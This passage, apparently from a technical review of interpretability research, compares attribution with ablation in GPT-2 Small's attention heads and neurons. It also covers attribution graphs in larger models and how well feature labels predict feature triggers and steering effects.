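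Kim and colleagues give no overall rate of disagreement among the explainers or among the scores. Such a rate would be hard to interpret, because only Llama saw the examples from across the activation range. The other two explanations came from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, and were based on different inputs. Van der Ben and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving two explainers the same ten examples. The ICC for detection was 0.75 and 0.85 in the two language models, so changing the explainer mattered much less than changing the examples. Agreement between explainers is also limited evidence, because three models that saw only the Quora questions for neuron 221 would probably all have answered "song titles".

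Three experts used the tool to sort the features into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Number of features, lowest and highest count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well explained | The explanations match the examples | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | 70 to 1,187 |
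| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic, field or tone | 243 to 731 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18 to 57 |

In one example of incoherent splitting, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate feature. The explanations of both features were accurate, and an expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two features.

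All three experts attributed most failures to noisy activation in the SAE and relatively few to the explainers. The exact counts are not very reliable, because each expert labeled only about 100 features and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. On 233 features that one of the researchers had labeled more carefully, the experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

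On the same 233 features, automatic scores did a poor job of finding noisy features. A procedure that used only the tool's default cutoffs correctly identified 10% of the noisy features, compared with 67% to 87% for the experts, and classified 58% of them as well explained. Its cutoff for a good explanation was an average score of 0.35, which is below the 0.5 that random guessing gives, so a stricter cutoff might have caught more noisy features.

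It is also uncertain how many of the features labeled noisy are really noise. The experts disagreed mainly about how strictly to separate noisy features from well-explained ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features, and features best described by their effect on the output, may need their own category. In the current scheme, a feature with four clear but unrelated triggers could be mistaken for one with no pattern. An engineer who followed that diagnosis would retrain the SAE when the feature only needed a longer description.

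## GPT-2 components for which attribution and ablation disagree

Attribution and ablation give very different estimates of the importance of several well-studied components of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### Direct logit attribution

Researchers call a language model's scores for the possible next tokens *logits*. *Direct logit attribution* divides one logit among the components that produced it, much as Cammarata's team divided the curve detector's weighted sum among its inputs. Every attention head and neuron adds its output to the residual stream, so the final state of the stream is a sum of outputs Cᵢ. The model normalizes this sum, which amounts to dividing it by a scale S that grows with the stream's length. It then takes the dot product with a learned direction wₜ for each token t. If S stays at its value for the current input, each component has a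 definite share of the logit:

direct effect of component i on token t = (wₜ · Cᵢ) / S

The shares add up to the logit, apart from constants. Each share measures only what a component writes directly to the output, not its effects through later components.

Ablation includes those responses. It can show a larger effect than attribution, because later components relied on the one removed, or a smaller one, because they make up for the loss. It also lets S change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation as

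self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed component's direct effect

Suppose component A adds 3 points to the answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1. Self-repair is then −1 − (−3) = 2. A second component, B, can supply those 2 points in two ways:

| | Backup: intact | Backup: A removed | Erasure: intact | Erasure: A removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
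| Component B | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer's logit | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the backup case, B contributes only when A is gone, so A supplies 3 of the 7 points in normal use. In the erasure case, B normally cancels 2 of A's 3 points and stops when A is removed, so A's net contribution in normal use is only 1. Attribution gives 3 and ablation gives 1 in both cases, so a researcher also has to measure B before and after the ablation to tell them apart. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reports both patterns in a real model.

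### The name-mover heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The paper measured performance as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

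To find the heads that produce the answer, the researchers also ran the model on versions of the sentences with three unrelated names. They then inserted each head's output from that run into the original run, but only along paths to the logits that pass through no other head. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out as supporting the right name (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). The researchers called these heads *name movers* because they attend mostly to the right name and copy it to the output. When they simulated each name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

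Removing all three heads should therefore have ruined the model's performance, but it lowered the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18 points. When the team repeated the search without the name movers, it found other heads supplying the answer and called the eight most influential *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the subject, which is the wrong name.

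In normal use, the three name movers are mostly responsible for producing the name, as attribution indicates, and ablation is misleading on this point. But the 5% figure from ablation correctly indicates that GPT-2 Small does not need them. Someone who tried to disable the behavior by deleting the heads with the largest direct effects would fail.

Comparing a circuit with the intact model would not have revealed the backup heads. The full 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues identified came within 0.46 points of the model's logit difference, while a simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1. The simpler circuit was much less accurate only when the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, because the model still had backup heads that could compensate for the loss.

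### How much later components compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

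One study used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced a whole layer's output with its output on a different prompt (*resample ablation*). For most prompts and layers, this changed the favored token's logit less than the layer's direct effect suggested. When attention layers in the middle of the network were removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery was backup by a later attention layer. The rest came from weaker erasure, as later layers of neurons that had been lowering the logit now lowered it less.

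Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their smaller models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost head, so removing a head that had supported the right token made that token more likely.

Part of the compensation came from no component at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which lowers S and makes all the remaining contributions larger. If the scale is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and nothing else responds, then

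change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The 2% change in scale adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 to the logit, and losing the head's contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The effect was strongest with zero ablation, which shortens the residual stream most. In one small model, zero ablation of a last-layer head could raise the logit of a token that the head had been promoting.

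Despite their name, most backup heads probably do their work even when no other head has been ablated. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text. When the researchers gave these heads the residual stream state that the name movers normally read, the heads began copying names on the original task too. One explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one leaves a signal that it is done. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and some kinds of head do not seem to have substitutes.

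Self-repair interferes less with searches for important components than the 5% figure suggests. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so ablation will still identify them even if it understates their effects by half. It is more likely to miss heads of moderate importance and heads used in a narrow task where compensation is almost complete.

### Attention head 10.7

Wang and colleagues' search also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that made the model less likely to predict the right name. They called these heads *negative name movers* and speculated that they help the model hedge to avoid a high loss when it is wrong. Other researchers had found heads in large models that make the model less likely to continue a repeated passage as it did before.

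*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a single description of head 10.7 that covers both behaviors. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict a second "love", and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

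The team first sampled completions of ordinary web text from the 5% on which the head affected the output most, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. They then examined the weights and found that, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. In a simplified calculation of where the head attends, a predicted token matched its own earlier occurrence better than it matched any other token for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

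To measure how much of the head's behavior this role explains, they compared two ablations. One replaced the head's whole direct contribution with its average. The other kept only the copy suppression, by limiting the head to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly and allowing it only to lower their logits. The share explained is

1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(everything removed)

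where D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If removing everything gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, the role would explain 77% of the effect. The actual figure was 76.9%. On the 1% of completions where the head had the largest effect, it was 88.1%.

This is strong evidence that the head has one main role. The remaining 23% may include other functions, or copy suppression that the team's definition excludes. The description also does not predict how strongly the head will act in a given context. The percentage covers only the head's direct effect, but that effect accounts for most of its influence on the model's accuracy.

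The head does lower the right answer's logit on the name task, as originally measured. This result was misleading about the head's general role because the right answer in every sentence of that task is a name that has already appeared. Copying is therefore always right, so a head that restrains copying always seems harmful. As with the BERT neuron, the narrow dataset caused the mistake. On ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions overall. McDougall and colleagues found that removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

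Copy suppression also partly explains why ablating the name movers causes only a 5% drop. When the name movers are ablated, they stop promoting "Mary", so heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress. This is the erasure pattern from the example above, and it accounts for 39% of the self-repair on the name task. The name movers' direct effects therefore somewhat overstate their net contribution, while the 5% drop greatly understates it. Ablating head 10.7 also understates its contribution, because head 11.10 can then take over some of the suppression.

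### Entropy neurons

For some neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, it was attribution that failed. They have unusually large output weights but hardly change any token's logit relative to the others. Training penalizes large weights, so useless ones should have shrunk. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed what these *entropy neurons* do. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.)

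The final state of the residual stream is a vector with 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions in it have almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write nearly all their output into those directions. This adds almost nothing to wₜ · C for any token, but it makes the vector longer, so S rises and every logit shrinks. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron doubles S, the logits become 2 and 1, so the first token is still more likely, but its probability falls to 73%.

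Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons twice, once with S free to change and once with S fixed at its original value. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained when S was fixed. Similar neurons exist in several other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

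Neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest of its kind, makes the model's predictions worse when they are right and prevents large losses when they are confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss. Its effect is easiest to see in repeated text, where models become very confident. Researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the second copy, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

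Direct attribution correctly showed that these neurons favor no particular token, but it understated their importance because its formula assumes that S does not change. An ablation with S fixed would have understated it too. Rushing and Nanda sensibly recommend fixing S as one way to keep an ablated model closer to normal operation, since the change in S may be a side effect that obscures the role of a head such as a name mover. But an entropy neuron's role is to change S, so fixing S would hide it. Running the ablation with and without S fixed can separate a component's effect through S from its other effects.

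Stolfo and colleagues also studied a neuron in another model, Pythia 410M, that lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because without the neuron the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur. The attribution was correct but easy to misread, because whether these logit changes move the predictions toward or away from the token frequencies depends on what the rest of the model is already predicting.

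### Attribution graphs in larger models

Working through a model head by head is slow, and most heads have many functions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method to map how a model handles one prompt, and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute. Replacing those layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* made of features that people can try to label. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, they add the remaining errors back as constants so that the replacement's outputs exactly match the original's.

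An *attribution graph* shows the active features and the links between them. The strength of a link is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, with attention and S fixed at their original values. To measure indirect influence, the team rescales the strengths so that the links into each feature add up to 1, multiplies them along each path and adds the results. If feature A has a link of 0.1 to a token and a link of 0.5 to feature B, and B has a link of 0.4 to the same token, A's influence on the token is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

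On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the original model. Total influence, which includes indirect paths, predicted the effect on the output better than direct links did, and direct links predicted it better than activation did. They also compared each feature's influence on later features with the measured effect of ablating it. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a good guide to which effects were large but were wrong about many individual pairs.

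The share of predictions that interventions confirmed is different from a correlation, and it would be hard to interpret. With attention fixed, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct link, because both rely on the same weights. A more meaningful test is whether the predicted effects continue through later features to the output. Ameisen and colleagues usually found that they did in their case studies, but these tests were coarse because the team often changed several features together, tried different layers and used the one with the largest effect.

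One case study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph contained separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments support separate paths but not an exact account of the arithmetic.

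Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the replacement and original models in the same way and compared their responses. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They then diverged from layer to layer, especially in size. The researchers suspect that fixing S is partly responsible.

The GPT-2 cases suggest which effects attribution graphs will miss. With the normalization scale S fixed, a graph leaves out the main effect of an entropy neuron. It also leaves out components that become active only after an ablation, and the paper acknowledges that these could dampen an intervention. Because attention is fixed too, the graph doesn't show why a head copied one name instead of another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about "Aunt Sally", for example, the graph traced the answer to the earlier "Sally" but not to the matching word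 "Aunt", which had directed the model's attention there.

Later work has tested graphs in other settings. *DifFRACT* (2026) built them for the image generator FLUX.1 and ablated single features in the original model. The graphs agreed with the ablations about as well as Ameisen and colleagues had found, although the tests were not identical. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), ablating the features and paths that a graph identified changed the output probability much more than ablating random ones. Random features are a fairly weak control, because they may come from layers where every feature has little effect. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a better control, drawing as many random features from each layer as the tested group contains.

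Which model the researchers intervene on also matters. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes interventions on the replacement model, again with attention fixed. These can show that the graph describes the replacement correctly, but the original model may work differently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes more generally that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test. It treats a graph as a hypothesis until someone changes a feature and observes the effect on the original model's output.

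Published case studies also come from the prompts on which the method worked. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the researchers who applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The review also notes that two transcoder features can have similar top-activating examples and directly promote similar tokens, yet have different effects when researchers intervene on them. Such features would have nearly identical labels, and only their links to other features could explain the difference.

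## Language-model features described by their triggers and by their effects

Attribution and ablation estimate how much a unit matters to an output. Someone who wants to steer a model, or search it for a behavior, also needs to know what the unit represents. For language models, people usually get this from a label based on the examples that activate the unit most strongly, and they often treat the label as if it also described the unit's effect on the output.

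### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activations on ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. About 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

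In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of these top-scoring labels. Their *observational mode* treats a label as a claim that the neuron is active on every string that fits the label and on no others. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and wrote a sentence around each one. The team also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged which of them fit the label.

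On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their labels, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit the labels. GPT-4's labels do contain information, since labels paired with random neurons predicted almost nothing. But even among the best 0.6%, the labels poorly predict what a neuron will respond to.

The original score can easily miss such errors. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts do, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

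Some of the errors show what the labels left out. A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to days after the word "on", but it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on" and did not respond to some days elsewhere. Another, labeled "small or minor changes", responded about as strongly to words for big changes. In most cases, however, the strings that activated a neuron but did not fit its label formed a coherent group unrelated to the label. This suggests that many of the neurons were polysemantic and that GPT-4 had labeled only one of their meanings.

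The test is strict because it counts any positive activation, however weak. Curve detector 3b:379 would also have done badly on it, since it is weakly active on many images without an obvious curve. But weak activations can't explain why the GPT-2 neurons were not active at all on 36% of the strings that fit their descriptions.

### Swapping activations between prompts

The second test, the *intervention mode*, measures whether the labeled concept affects the output through the neurons. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers rerun this prompt but replace a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the year affects the output through that neuron, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as predicted.

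Huang and colleagues grouped neurons whose labels concerned the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. These groups covered 27% of all labels. For each concept, they chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as naming a country's capital. They then replaced the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting with those that had the highest-scoring labels for the concept.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked no better than choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did better than random, but much worse than a third method, which chose neurons that were highly active on the relevant tokens in the test prompts and not on other tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So a neuron's activations can help predict its effects, but the labels left out much of that information. The comparison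 slightly favors the third method because it used the test prompts to choose neurons.

The team found no task on which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer as predicted. This is only limited evidence against individual labels. If hundreds of neurons represent the year, changing one leaves the others representing 2023, and the answer stays the same even if that neuron's label is perfect. The result does show that editing one neuron based on its label is unlikely to change the answer as intended.

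Part of the difficulty is that the labels are vaguely worded. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". One label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it isn't clear whether that includes question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing such descriptions. That would remove the ambiguity, but a precise description of a neuron's inputs would still not describe its effects.

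### Descriptions from the output side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the effects directly. They compared three sources of evidence and had a language model, usually GPT-4o mini, write a short description from each.

The first is the usual set of top-activating examples. The second, *vocabulary projection*, needs no input text at all. It takes the direction v that the feature adds to the model and computes

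w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalization step and the rows of W_U are the token directions used in direct logit attribution, so w has one score for each token. Unlike direct logit attribution, the calculation applies to the feature's direction by itself instead of its contribution on a particular prompt. The describing model receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

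For example, suppose a model has two dimensions, the normalized direction is (1, −1), and the rows of W_U are (2, −1) for "war", (1, 1) for "the" and (−1, 1) for "peace". The scores are 2 + 1 = 3, 1 − 1 = 0 and −1 − 1 = −2, so the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "peace".

The third source, *token change*, measures the feature's effect by steering. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages, set the feature to a high value, and average the change in every token's logit. They then rank the tokens by this average and give the describing model the 20 at each end. Unlike vocabulary projection, this method includes what later layers do with the feature, but the result depends on the value chosen for steering. Both methods need far less computation than a search for top-activating examples, but they can only describe effects that show up as particular tokens.

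### Testing descriptions on inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence was scored by the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The description passed if the first five sentences had a higher average score than the other five.

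For the output test, the researchers steer the model with the feature at four values while it continues three short openings, such as "I think", which produces 12 texts. They choose the values so that the steered predictions differ from the normal ones by set amounts of KL divergence. They do the same for two random features as controls. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

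Their feature that is active on business competition and promotes war shows why the tests can disagree. The label "business competition" should pass the input test, because sentences about rival companies activate the feature, but it would probably fail the output test, because the steered texts should be about war. The label "war" may fail the input test if sentences about battles and sieges don't activate the feature, though the judge should easily match it to the steered texts. A description that combines the two, such as "promotes the concept of war in business and social settings", has a good chance of passing both tests.

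The input test is lenient, however. Suppose the feature has an activation of 0 on four of the five sentences written for "war", but an activation of 4 on the fifth, which happens to mention a trade war. The average is 0.8, compared with 0 for the unrelated sentences, so the label passes even though most of its examples did not activate the feature.

The results below cover two sets of SAE features, one trained on the output of Llama 3.1 8B's neuron layers and the other on GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Each figure is the percentage of descriptions that passed, with a margin of error of two or three points.

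| Source of the description | Llama, input test | Llama, output test | GPT-2, input test | GPT-2, output test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-activating examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| One description from all three kinds of evidence | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| The three descriptions joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

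The paper's main finding is that descriptions from top-activating examples do much better on the input test, while those from vocabulary projection and token change do better on the output test, by a smaller and less consistent margin. The output-test advantage was clear for features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where 56.5% of descriptions from vocabulary projection passed, compared with 49.2% of those from top-activating examples. On Llama, only token change has a lead, and it is within the margin of error. On GPT-2, the three methods are practically tied.

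Combining the evidence gave the best results on both tests. A single description written from all the evidence did best on the input test, perhaps because a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include something that activates the feature. Adding output evidence helped, but even the best descriptions failed the output test for roughly half of these features.

### A hand comparison of 100 features

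The test scores do not show how the descriptions differ, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the descriptions from top-activating examples with those from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma 2 features.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
| --- | --- |
| Similar | 41% |
| Complementary, each covering a different aspect of the feature | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
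| No clear relation | 13% |

In one complementary pair, the input description was "References to political events and milestones", while the output description was about days, weeks, weekends and months. A feature that is active in political news and promotes words for dates would fit both. In one pair whose descriptions were unrelated, the input description mentioned notable locations, organizations and events, and the output description mentioned self-reflection and purpose.

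These percentages do not apply to SAE features in general, because the comparison included only descriptions that passed both the input test and the output test. In a preliminary trial on the same family of SAEs, only about 41% of descriptions from vocabulary projection passed the input test. The restriction therefore probably excluded most features, especially those whose triggers and effects differ most, since an output description of such a feature tends to fail the input test. The share of all features with similar descriptions is probably lower than 41%.

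The 13% with no clear relation are hard to interpret. Some of these features may have a trigger and an effect that people would not connect. In other cases, one of the descriptions may be wrong, since a meaningless description passes the output test a third of the time and the input test is lenient. The complementary pairs are better evidence that a feature can have two correct descriptions, because a person can see how the two descriptions fit together.

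### Activating "dead" features

Output descriptions can also help when there are no top-activating examples. Researchers call an SAE feature *dead* if nothing in their dataset activates it. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of features are dead. The SAE may have learned a useless direction, or the dataset may lack text that would activate the feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features and used the output methods to guess what would activate each one. Gemini wrote 150 sentences per feature based on the descriptions, and a program assembled many more prompts from the promoted and suppressed tokens. Of the features from the residual stream, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% of those from the neuron layers.

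One of the revived features, in layer 23, had the output description "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and steering with it produced text about games, so both its trigger and its effect matched the description.

Most of the others have weaker support. Ordinary sentences written by Gemini activated only 12% of the revived features. For 73%, the successful prompt was a single token after the marker that opens every text. People rarely give a model such input, and features can behave strangely near that marker. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* lists features in Llama 3.1 8B that are far more active on the marker than on any normal text. A matched control, using the same number of prompts built from another feature's tokens, would show how often a feature activates just because many odd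 prompts were tried. The experiment still shows that "dead" often means only that the feature did not activate on one dataset.

### Scoring features by their roles

Arad and colleagues wanted to know which features are useful for steering, and gave each feature two scores. Both start from vocabulary projection. Let L be the list of the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most. The *input score* compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. For each of 20 to 100 strongly activating sentences, the researchers record the token with the highest activation, then compute

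S_in = (number of recorded tokens that are in L) / (number of recorded tokens)

For the *output score*, they steer the feature on the neutral opening "In my experience," and see whether the model becomes more likely to produce a token from L. If the best-ranked token from L has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P with steering − P without steering

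Suppose the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens. Without steering, the best token from L has a probability close to 0, so P is also close to 0. With steering, the best token has rank 1 and a probability of 0.8, so P is (1 − 1/250,000) × 0.8, and S_out is almost exactly 0.8. Rank has little effect, since even a token ranked 2,500th would lose only 1% of its score, so in practice S_out is close to the increase in the probability of the feature's best token.

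Two features in Gemma 2 2B show the difference between a feature's triggers and its effects. One in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", and vocabulary projection also returns forms of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. With strong steering, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than writing "primary" itself. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes "hair", and with moderate steering the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

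Someone who picked features by their triggers would choose the first one to make the model write about primary things, but would get text about schools. The label would describe the input correctly, and the effect would also make sense, because the feature passes information to later layers about which word has just appeared.

The two scores were usually high at different depths. Among 100 random features per layer in two sizes of Gemma 2, those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. A low input score means only that a feature's triggers are not the tokens it promotes, so the feature for business competition and war could score 0 even if people found its triggers easy to recognize.

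A few features scored high on both. One in layer 18 activates on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering it made the model write "lenses", which is further down. These features seem to work partly like the one for "primary", by promoting what usually comes next.

### Choosing features that steer well

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score predicts successful steering. They counted how many tokens from a feature's list L appeared in each steered text. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 across all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 among features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. The improvement also appeared when they considered only later layers, so choosing later layers doesn't fully explain it.

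This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. The AxBench benchmark provides a better test. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the intended concept, reading fluently and following the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating on any one of them makes it low.

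| Gemma 2 9B on AxBench | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE steering, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering without selection, as Arad and colleagues measured it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly right if the starting point is AxBench's reported figures. But their own scores without selection were higher than AxBench's, perhaps because they used different instructions, and selection raised those scores by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The averages with selection also leave out concepts whose features scored too low, so they do not show that SAE steering works for every concept a user might want. Within these limits, the result supports choosing features by directly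 testing their effects, although asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well as steering with the selected features.

### Interpretability and steering across SAEs

If features have separate input and output roles, an SAE whose features are easy to describe is not necessarily good for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE for steering with AxBench, and for interpretability by how well a language model could use descriptions of the SAE's features to predict which new texts would activate them.

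They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one either steers better (a concordant pair) or worse (a discordant pair). Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

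Part of this relationship may come from sparsity, which can affect both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average tau fell to 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. Tau was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, but slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

The relationship nearly disappeared when the team kept only features that seemed useful for steering. They chose features by how much steering changed the probability of the model's most likely next token, then kept the best-performing group for each SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, this raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while selection by output score raised it to 0.233. The correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The paper gives the advantage over output scores as 52.5%, but this is a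 difference between two percentage gains. The steering scores themselves were 13% to 41% higher.)

These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether an easily described feature steers better than an obscure one in the same SAE. Paulo and colleagues had earlier compared scores for individual features. Arad and colleagues summarize the result as a weak negative correlation between how well descriptions match a feature's inputs and how well they match its causal role. Both comparisons are reasons not to treat a high interpretability score as evidence that a feature will control the model.

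### The coffee feature

A label can also be wrong about a feature whose triggers and effects agree. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B that is labeled "references to coffee" but activates on the token "coff".

The researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. Normally, the model continued with "coffin". When they steered the feature strongly negative, it wrote "casket" instead. The model could still write about the object, so the steering seems to have suppressed a piece of spelling without affecting the concept. If the feature represented coffee, steering it should have had little effect on a sentence about a funeral.

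The same model has a feature in layer 18 that is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and behaves as expected. It is active on "coffee", "espresso" and the corresponding words in German and Japanese. Steering it up changed the favorite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee.

The paper argues that features like the one for "coff" undermine the claim that SAEs extract interpretable features, because the goal was to find human concepts, not character sequences. This is a fair criticism of the claim that SAE features generally match human concepts, but it seems too harsh on this feature. "The token 'coff'" is a short, understandable description that fits both the activations and the steering result. A feature for a piece of a word is also unsurprising three layers before the end of a 32-layer model, since the model produces its output one token at a time. The error is in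 the label, probably because "coffee" is much more common than "coffin" and dominated the examples used to write it.

Another feature was similarly mislabeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It activated after words such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. A better label would solve much of the problem here too.

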